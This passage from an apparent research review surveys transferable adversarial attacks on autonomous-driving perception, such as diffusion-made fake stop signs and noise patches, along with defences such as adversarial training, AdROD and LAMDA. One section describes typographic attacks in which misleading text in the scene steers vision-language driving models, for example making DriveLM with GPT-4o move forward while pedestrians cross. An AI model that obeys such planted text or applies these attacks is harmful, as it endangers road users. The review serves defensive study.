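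DiffSign's advantage depends on both its surrogate detector and its diffusion model. Removing the detector term from the objective cut the success rate on stop signs from 82.2% to 0.9%. For a Chinese speed-limit sign, which was probably rare in the diffusion model's training data, the success rate was 14.6%. It rose to 82.5% when the process started from a picture of the real sign, which fits the idea that the attack needs some of the sign's own features.

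Outdoors, the researchers filmed printed fakes 60 cm across from up to 30 metres away. On a sunny day, with the camera straight ahead, the fake stop sign fooled YOLOv4 in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres, which the researchers suggest is because YOLOv4 is poor at detecting small objects. DETR, the most resistant target in the simulation at 42%, reported the stop sign in 99% of outdoor frames. However, one fake filmed from straight ahead is a much less varied test than 1,000 composite pictures, so the 99% doesn't override the weaker simulation result. At night, the stop-sign attack's success rate fell to 47.8%.

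### The features that detectors and people use

Both teams tested which parts of a stop sign matter to detectors and which to people. The NDD figures come from one diffusion model, DeepFloyd IF, with detection averaged over five detectors. "People" is the share of survey participants who said the image contained a stop sign.

| Feature removed or altered | NDD, detectors | NDD, people | DiffSign, detection | DiffSign, people |
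|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 56% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shape | 66% | 19% | 62% | 35% |
| Colour | 88% | 11% | 69% | 28% |
| Text | 88% | 7% | 82% | 19% |
| Pattern | 82% | 25% | 71% | 37% |
| All four | 32% | 8% | 54% | 16% |

In both studies, changing the text reduces human recognition more than any other single change, while changing the shape affects detectors most. An octagon without the word STOP therefore exploits a real difference between people and detectors. The DiffSign paper draws the same conclusion about shape and colour, although it mistakenly states that removing them increases the attack's success.

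Removing shared features weakens transfer, as the hypothesis predicts, but DiffSign still succeeds 54% of the time when its prompt removes all four features. Either some of the sign's appearance remains, or the detectors also respond to features that people don't notice. The DiffSign paper describes the reasons for the attack's transferability as poorly understood.

The training data may encourage this behaviour. The detectors in the stop-sign comparison were trained on COCO, whose only road-sign class is "stop sign". A detector can do well on COCO by treating almost any red octagon as a stop sign, because it never has to distinguish stop signs from other road signs. Many models would share this weakness, but it would come from the labels as much as from the networks. The comparison can't show whether DiffSign's stop signs would fool detectors trained to recognise many different signs.

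### Are these still adversarial examples?

A fake sign counts as an adversarial example only if people don't see the sign that the detector reports. In the DiffSign survey, 121 participants said whether each image contained a real sign of the target type.

| Image | Participants who saw the target sign | Participants who thought the image likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 90% | Not reported |
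| NDD with the word STOP | 68% | 63% |
| NDD without the word STOP | 26% | 18% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

By this measure, most DiffSign images qualify, but most NDD images with the word STOP do not. DiffSign has the same human recognition rate as SIB but a much higher transfer rate, so its advantage can't come simply from looking more like a real stop sign to people.

The wording of the question favours the attack, however, because participants could recognise a red octagon with a ghost on it as an altered stop sign and still answer that it wasn't a *real* one. The problem with the NDD survey is that only 65% of its participants reported a stop sign in photographs of real stop signs, so the finding that 93% did not see one in the altered-text images overstates how well those images disguise the sign.

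There is also a case for detecting DiffSign images as stop signs. Real stop signs fade, collect stickers and get covered in graffiti, and a car should still stop for them. An octagon with a picture in place of the word could be a vandalised stop sign, especially at a distance. A detector that rejected every such object would make fewer false detections but might miss damaged signs. Whether a particular image is an adversarial example is therefore partly a matter of degree, but an unnecessary emergency stop is dangerous for the driver either way.

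### Why DiffSign worked on cars when hiding attacks didn't

DiffSign tested printed fakes of a 5 km/h speed-limit sign and a "children crossing" sign by driving two production cars from different brands past them, with the fakes placed in front of the car or to one side. Each scenario had ten runs, and the signs appeared on the cars' displays in 97% of all runs. None of these tests used the fake stop sign, because one of the cars could not recognise stop signs.

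This is compatible with the near-total failure of hiding attacks on other cars. Spatial memorisation favours appearing attacks. A hiding attack also has to cancel out the features of a real sign that is still fully visible, whereas an appearing attack supplies those features itself. The two studies also used different cars and signs.

Being an appearing attack doesn't guarantee strong transfer, though. SIB and NDD were also appearing attacks, but they transferred much less well than DiffSign. In a driving simulator, DiffSign's fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while those from SIB and both versions of NDD never did. The researchers attribute this to range. In an outdoor comparison, YOLOv3 detected DiffSign's fake from up to 30 metres away, but SIB's only from about 15 metres, even though SIB had used YOLOv3 as its surrogate. If the car detects a fake very late, it may have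 too little time to react.

The car test has no reported control using a sign of the same shape and colours but without the optimisation. If a plain red ring around a picture also made the cars display a speed limit, the adversarial part of the pattern would matter less than the 97% suggests.

### Text that a driving model can read

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes camera images and a written question, such as how many cars are ahead or what the driver should do next, and answers in words. A typographic attack places readable, misleading text in the scene.

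In *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested readable text as an attack on four general-purpose models. They used a language model to write false answers to driving questions, then inserted the text into the images. The attack doesn't use a surrogate's gradients, so it isn't a transfer attack in the strict sense, but the same approach can work on any model that can read text in images.

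In the main comparison, only 7.0% of answers stayed exactly the same under the typographic attack, compared with 36.7% and 34.9% under gradient-based attacks made on two other vision-language models with a budget of 16 levels out of 255. The 7.0% matches the result for Qwen-VL on counting questions in simulated street scenes. For context, the table shows the share of answers that stayed the same with different versions of the text, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

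| Text in the image | Qwen-VL | Imp | VILA | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer to one question | 40.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% | 39.0% |
| False answers to several questions | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Several false answers with added instruction words | 7.0% | 8.5% | 9.5% | 14.0% |

A single false answer left 40.0% of Qwen-VL's answers unchanged, which is no better than the gradient-based attacks, assuming both were tested on the same questions. The advantage of text came from adding several false answers. All four models were similarly vulnerable to this version, which supports the hypothesis, but the extra text may also have disrupted their answers regardless of what it said. Testing irrelevant text of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

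Counting is also an easy target, because changing one number makes the answer wrong. On 1,000 questions about real traffic scenes, the attack left 32% to 52% of answers unchanged. The attacker must anticipate the question. The researchers inserted the text digitally, and they acknowledge that the attack could be much less consistent in real traffic.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (*CHAI*, 2025) used text to attack the decisions themselves. They tested DriveLM, which asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera views before choosing an action. The attacker tries to make the car move forward while pedestrians are crossing. The table gives the share of new images for which the model chose the attacker's action.

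| Model inside DriveLM | No attack | Misleading sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The sign added 80 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 18 for InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, reading better can make a model easier to attack with text, which is close to what the hypothesis predicts.

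However, these results are not evidence of transfer between models, because the researchers chose the wording and colours by querying the target model and use "transferability" to mean success on new images. They also found that the same word on a sign could fail with one set of colours and succeed with slightly different ones, so the text's meaning alone doesn't determine whether the attack works.

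A driving model can't avoid the problem by ignoring all text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives the example of a model that must obey a "Road Closed" sign but ignore a billboard reading "TURN RIGHT". When told to drive forward, an unprotected model in the study ignored the "Road Closed" sign. So a model that can read a sign won't necessarily follow it, whether or not the sign is genuine.

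### Noise also transfers between driving models

The best evidence against a simple advantage for readable text comes from *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026). They attacked three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, with patches that started as random noise and contained no deliberate text. They optimised each patch by querying one model about 6,000 times, then tested it on the other two.

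In one simulated scene, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing with the patch displayed on a bus shelter. The table gives the share of sampled frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted.

| Patch made on ↓ / Tested on → | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

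Fernandez and colleagues report that transferred patches kept 73% to 91% of their original success in this scene, and up to 92% in a motorway scene. They define this percentage as a patch's success rate on the target model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for, but one of their figures doesn't match that formula. For the LeapVAD patch tested on OmniDrive, the formula gives 72.1/71.7, or 101%. The paper reports 85%, which is the result of dividing 72.1% by 84.4%, the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch.

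The correction changes two of the paper's conclusions. OmniDrive replaces Dolphins as the model most exposed to transferred patches. The strongest two-way transfer is now between OmniDrive and LeapVAD. The paper had reported it between Dolphins and LeapVAD and attributed it to their similar image encoders. Similar encoders may still help transfer, but this matrix doesn't show that they do.

The high transfer rates also need a control, since the paper reports no test with an ordinary advertisement in the same position. Each rate comes from five simulated drives, with 8 to 12 frames sampled from each. For every target model, at least one transferred patch worked better than a universal patch made using all three models. The models may share a serious weakness, or a busy image beside the road may be enough to disturb them.

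Noise across the image can transfer as well. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) tests an attack that perturbs objects in 800 driving videos from BDD100K. The full attack also disrupts consistency between successive frames. The table gives the share of videos for which the model's description changed enough for the attack to count as a success.

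| Attack | Video-LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Dolphins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 25.2% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| Iterated gradient attack (PGD) | 47.2% | 44.8% | 36.2% |
| Full attack | 71.0% | 84.2% | 46.2% |

These rates aren't comparable with those for unsafe advice. An attack counts as successful here if the word overlap between the descriptions before and after it falls below 0.5, so a harmless rewording could count. The paper doesn't report how often the overlap falls that low with random noise or when a model describes the same clean video twice. The result for Video-LLaVA also isn't pure transfer, because the attack used captions that this model helped generate.

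Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that Dolphins resisted best because its developers trained it specifically for driving. But that training also gave it a specialised vocabulary. If Dolphins uses the same few phrases for many scenes, two descriptions can share most of their words even when one is wrong, and the attack will look weaker than it is.

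## Which defences reduce transfer?

To first order, a transferred perturbation raises the target's loss by about ε · ‖g_t‖₂ · cos θ. A defender can therefore try to shrink the target's gradient g_t, turn it away from the gradients of likely surrogates so that cos θ falls, or weaken the perturbation before it reaches the network. Checking outputs across several frames does not reduce this increase in loss, but it makes a single wrong output matter less.

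### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, developers attack a network during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. This should flatten the loss around each image and so shrink g_t, but it doesn't always. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) examined an Inception v3 network trained on one-step attacks. The network misclassified 26.6% of images altered with its own gradient, but 36.3% of those altered with Inception v4's gradient. Its own gradient was larger than that of an ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10), but the loss had become so curved that an attacker could no longer use the gradient to find effective changes to an image. Because of this effect, called gradient masking, a defence can do well in a white-box test and still fail against transferred attacks.

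The paper's remedy was to generate some of the training examples using other, fixed networks. The table gives error rates for Inception-ResNet v2 on ImageNet, including the worst result from 20 attacks created using networks that played no part in training.

| Training | Clean images | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 27.0% |

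Later attacks overcame much of this protection. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), which introduced the Translation Invariance Method, reached an average success rate of 82% against eight defences, including ensemble adversarial training, by transfer alone.

*PubDef* revived the idea for a narrower threat, an attacker who uses a public model as the surrogate. It trains the target on adversarial examples from only three or four public models, chosen because they were trained differently. The test covered 264 combinations of surrogate and attack, and the last column gives the target's accuracy under the most successful combination.

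| Defence on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

A white-box attack still reduces PubDef's accuracy to zero. The training has probably made the network resistant to the directions that public models tend to produce, rather than making its gradient small in general. An attacker who trains a private surrogate might therefore get around the defence, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also covers only small changes to each pixel, so its results don't apply to patches.

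### Making networks differ

A system that combines several networks gains little if one attack fools them all. Diversity training, the subject of *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), aims to make the members fail on different inputs. A related method, ADP, rewards the members for making different predictions, but different predictions don't guarantee different gradients. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) pointed out that if ADP reduced transfer between networks, attacks made on a copy of the system should fail too. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then defeated ADP with an attack designed for it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found that combining weak defences did not produce a strong one.

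More recent diversity methods have a mixed record. In PubDef's CIFAR-10 test, two of them, DVERGE and TRS, were combined with adversarial training and kept 59.6% and 66.7% accuracy under the worst transfer attack. A single adversarially trained network did better, with 68.8%. On CIFAR-100, TRS beat the single network, 39.1% to 32.8%.

Giving each ensemble member a differently transformed image did little to reduce transfer. When Liao and colleagues used shifts, flips and rotations, an attack on one member cut the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.6% on average. Transformations that destroy information, such as compression, left accuracy at around 50%. Adding more members made little difference.

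The best results on driving detectors come from a defence that varies both the network and its input. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator that turns random numbers into new versions of a YOLO detector for every frame. Each version also receives the image with its pixels shuffled within small blocks, in an order specific to that version, and is trained on images shuffled that way. A patch optimised with one version's gradient should therefore reach the next version with its pixels in the wrong order.

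The table shows what each part contributed against SysAdv, an existing attack that hides stop signs. The attacker made the patch on the undefended detector. The system ran ten versions and kept every detection that any of them made.

| Source of variation | Attack success rate | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.8% | 56.2 |
| Different weights | 61.3% | 54.4 |
| Different scrambling | 49.8% | 47.6 |
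| Both | 19.5% | 42.4 |

The second row shows how often the detectors failed together. If the patch had fooled each version 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would have fooled all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The measured rate was 61.3%, so changing only the weights evidently left the versions with much the same weakness.

Accuracy on clean images fell because keeping every detection also kept many false ones. A rule that keeps a low-confidence box only where the versions strongly disagree brought mAP back to 54.1. The full system still takes about 13 times as long per image as the plain detector, and ran at only 5.4 frames per second on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles.

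Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew AdROD's generator but not the random numbers. Patches optimised on two generated versions succeeded in 25.7% of cases, up from 19.5%. Patches optimised on ten succeeded in 15.3%, but they fooled even the undefended detector only 22.2% of the time, so the attacker's optimisation had failed and a better optimiser might do more damage.

### Cleaning the input

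Input purification tries to remove the perturbation before the network sees it. If C is the cleaning step, the change in the target's loss becomes roughly

Δℓ_t ≈ [C(x + δ) − C(x)] · g_t

with g_t now taken at the cleaned image. Cleaning works if C gives nearly the same result with and without the perturbation, which in effect shrinks the gradient of the whole system. It doesn't matter which surrogate the attacker used, but it matters a great deal what the perturbation looks like.

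Wu and colleagues compared five such defences on patches made for the undefended detector. LGS smooths areas with sharp changes in brightness, SAC uses a second network to find and remove patches, Jedi looks for areas with unusually complex texture, and ObjectSeeker repeats the detection with different parts of the image covered. The percentages are attack success rates, so lower values mean a stronger defence.

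| Defence | Stop sign, SysAdv | Person, square patch | Person, rectangular patch | Car, fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 58.7% | 68.5% | 91.3% |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 56.7% | 67.4% | 89.5% |
| LGS | 52.1% | 29.8% | 56.3% | 64.8% |
| SAC | 72.8% | 12.4% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| Jedi | 65.5% | 33.2% | 58.7% | 88.2% |
| ObjectSeeker | 65.1% | 33.6% | 52.4% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 19.0% | 64.6% | 67.6% | 61.4% |
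| AdROD | 19.5% | 8.8% | 17.2% | 24.7% |

SAC removes most of the effect of a square patch on a person but none of the effect of the patch on a stop sign. Adversarial training protects the class covered in training but not people. These transfers are fairly easy because the attacker had the original version of the detector that each defence protects. Patches made on an unrelated detector would probably succeed less often, with or without a defence.

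### Do similar defences share weak points?

If two defences are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions, breaking a public one could help an attacker break a private one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this on ordinary photographs in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026). They placed eight purifiers, one at a time, in front of the same undefended ResNet-50. Two were simple filters, one was JPEG compression, and five were diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then use a generative model to remove it. The attacker optimised each perturbation through a ninth purifier, DDIM, with a limit of 4 levels out of 255.

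| Purifier | Errors without attack | Errors under plain PGD | Errors under attack through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| Average of all eight | 7.3% | 16.5% | 79.5% |

(The paper's own averages, 25.7% for PGD and 80.4% for the stronger attack, also include the classifier with no purifier.)

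The purifiers stop attacks that ignore them but mostly fail against attacks optimised through a similar purifier. However, the attacker in this experiment had full knowledge of the ResNet-50 behind every purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, since perturbations optimised through the mean filter fooled the system with DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. That result shows that the choice of surrogate purifier matters, but not how well the attack transfers when the classifier is also unknown, as it would be in a car. At the same budget, plain PGD examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled other undefended classifiers only 2.8% of the time.

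Adversarially trained classifiers also share weak points, but these are much less dangerous than the ones purifiers share. The researchers marked each pixel value as raising the loss, lowering it or barely affecting it, which gives a coarse measure of gradient alignment. The marks tended to agree between two robust classifiers but hardly did between two ordinary ones. Robust training therefore seems to shrink g_t while raising cos θ with other robust models. The smaller gradient matters more at this budget, since the average transfer rate of PGD examples between these classifiers was only 5.8%. It rose to 37.2% with a budget of 16 levels.

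The same marking method is less convincing for purifiers, where it records how the cleaned image responds to random noise. Two purifiers that smooth most of the picture will get similar maps whether or not they share a weakness an attacker can use.

### Teaching sign classifiers with language

For traffic signs, MohajerAnsari and colleagues' method LAMDA (August 2026) tries to change which features a classifier learns, without showing it any adversarial examples. A vision-language model describes each type of sign in words, such as a red octagon with white letters, and a text encoder turns the descriptions and the names of the signs into lists of numbers. During training, the classifier learns to produce image features close to the encoded description of the correct sign. It also learns from the encoded names which signs are similar. Training is the only stage that uses the language part,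 so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

The attacks were transferred, not white-box, and consisted of the same GTSRB-CNN examples used to test the ordinary classifiers, plus a matching set for LISA made on LISA-CNN. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ordinary training.

| Dataset and network | Clean | Natural light | Shadow | Printable patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
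| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | +4.0 | +3.6 | +12.5 | +4.4 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | +3.9 | +2.3 | +9.3 | +5.1 |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | +0.5 | +1.0 | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | +1.0 | +4.3 | +8.2 | +1.9 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | −0.2 | +2.4 | +4.7 | +3.6 |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | +0.9 | +13.2 | +6.5 | +7.9 |
| LISA, Swin-T | +0.9 | +11.3 | +4.5 | +2.1 |
| LISA, ViT-B/16 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +10.2 | +2.8 |

Accuracy under attack rose in all 24 cases, though not always because of greater robustness. For the two ResNets on GTSRB, the gain under natural light is smaller than the gain on clean images, so a generally better classifier could account for it. The shadow results are harder to explain that way. The published gains also put all four networks at 99.99% on clean GTSRB images, which is oddly uniform.

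When the researchers replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, ResNet-18's accuracy on shadow attacks fell to 6.4 points below its accuracy with ordinary training, which suggests that the content of the descriptions matters. They also put a printed patch on a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and LAMDA's classifiers read it correctly in 12.

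Nine standard defences did much worse. On GTSRB, they lowered accuracy on shadow attacks in 31 of 36 combinations of defence and network, and on clean images in 30. Training with blurred and noisy images lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy on shadows by 23.3 points, and randomly resizing and padding the image lowered ResNet-34's accuracy on clean signs by 22.6 points. However, JPEG compression raised ResNet-18's accuracy against the printable patch by 8.7 points, twice LAMDA's gain. Shadows are broad and smooth, so they have little fine detail for compression to remove.

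Some of the competing defences may have been poorly tuned. Randomised smoothing, for example, cut ResNet-18's accuracy on clean LISA signs by 72 points, even though the researchers had searched for its best configuration. The comparison also excluded adversarial training because it allowed only clean training data. The researchers did not attack LAMDA's own classifiers directly or measure their gradients, so it is unknown whether the method shrinks the gradient or only points it in a different direction from the gradients of the two small surrogates.

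### Why old patches flatter a defence

A defence that has learned what adversarial patches look like may fail when their style changes. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), SAC scored 0.996 out of 1 at spotting attacks on YOLOv8 and 0.000 on a smaller set of 75 attacks on YOLOR.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences on 94 kinds of patch, then retrained three of them on a varied collection of patches that included T-SEA but not AdvCloak. The table gives the average precision for detecting people after the defence is applied (higher is better).

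| Defence | T-SEA, original | T-SEA, retrained | AdvCloak, original | AdvCloak, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 51.8 | 71.6 | 4.2 | 71.3 |
| Adyolo | 66.6 | 72.5 | 18.3 | 22.4 |
| NAPGuard | 83.6 | 86.3 | 52.2 | 73.2 |

The original SAC offered some protection against T-SEA but almost none against AdvCloak, so testing it only on T-SEA would have overstated how well it protects against other attacks. Retraining on varied patches fixed this weakness in SAC but hardly helped Adyolo.

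Most defences also failed to stop natural-looking patches. SAC recovered no average precision against GNAP, one such patch. However, GNAP was a weak attack, leaving average precision at 73.5 without any defence, compared with 36.6 for T-SEA.

An attacker who knows the defence can also adapt the patch to evade it. LGS detects sharp changes in brightness, so Wu and colleagues tried a smoother version of SysAdv, which succeeded 37.5% of the time on the undefended detector and 41.4% with LGS. Zheng and colleagues found that adapted patches easily bypassed SAC too. PAD, which relies on a large segmentation model, was much harder to bypass but needed about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car.

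Zheng and colleagues made their patches on the same detectors they tested, using images of people in everyday scenes. Wu's team used driving objects, but the stop-sign attacks it named were RP2, FTE and SysAdv. Neither team tested AdvAD, which Zhu and colleagues optimised on two detectors at once and report still worked after printing. It is therefore unknown how well these defences would work against the patches most likely to transfer.

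### Checking across frames and sensors

A patch rarely works equally well at every distance, and a system that tracks objects over time can exploit this. A second mode of AdROD normally runs only the plain detector and predicts where each object should appear next. If a sign disappears for three frames without first shrinking or leaving the view, the system switches on the varied detectors and searches for it. The network's gradient is unchanged, but the disappearance caused by the attack now triggers the defence.

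Wu and colleagues drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed SysAdv patch. The undefended detector missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres away and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the patch succeeded in 5.8% of frames with the tracking mode and 2.5% with all ten detectors always on. The tracking mode adds only 3% to the computing time in normal driving. The gains were smaller with another camera on a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, where tracking reduced the success rate of a high-resolution patch from 75.9% to 34.5%.

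Like spatial memorisation in production cars, the check fails if the detector never detects the sign. It also has fewer frames to use at high speed. In a driving simulator, the tracking mode stopped the car at every sign at speeds up to 35 km/h but occasionally missed one at 40 km/h.

Tracking of this kind does nothing against appearing attacks. Requiring several detections before the car reacts can filter out a false sign that flickers briefly, but a well-made printed fake stays in view for many frames. The requirement also makes a real sign easier to hide.

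Adding lidar could help with detecting pedestrians and vehicles. Lidar measures shape with laser pulses, and a printed pattern barely alters a person's shape, so a patch optimised on camera networks should have almost no effect on it. However, lidar can't detect the number printed on a flat sign, and attackers can feed it false points by other methods. Wu's team tested only cameras, so its results don't show how many transferred patches would be caught by comparing camera and lidar detections.
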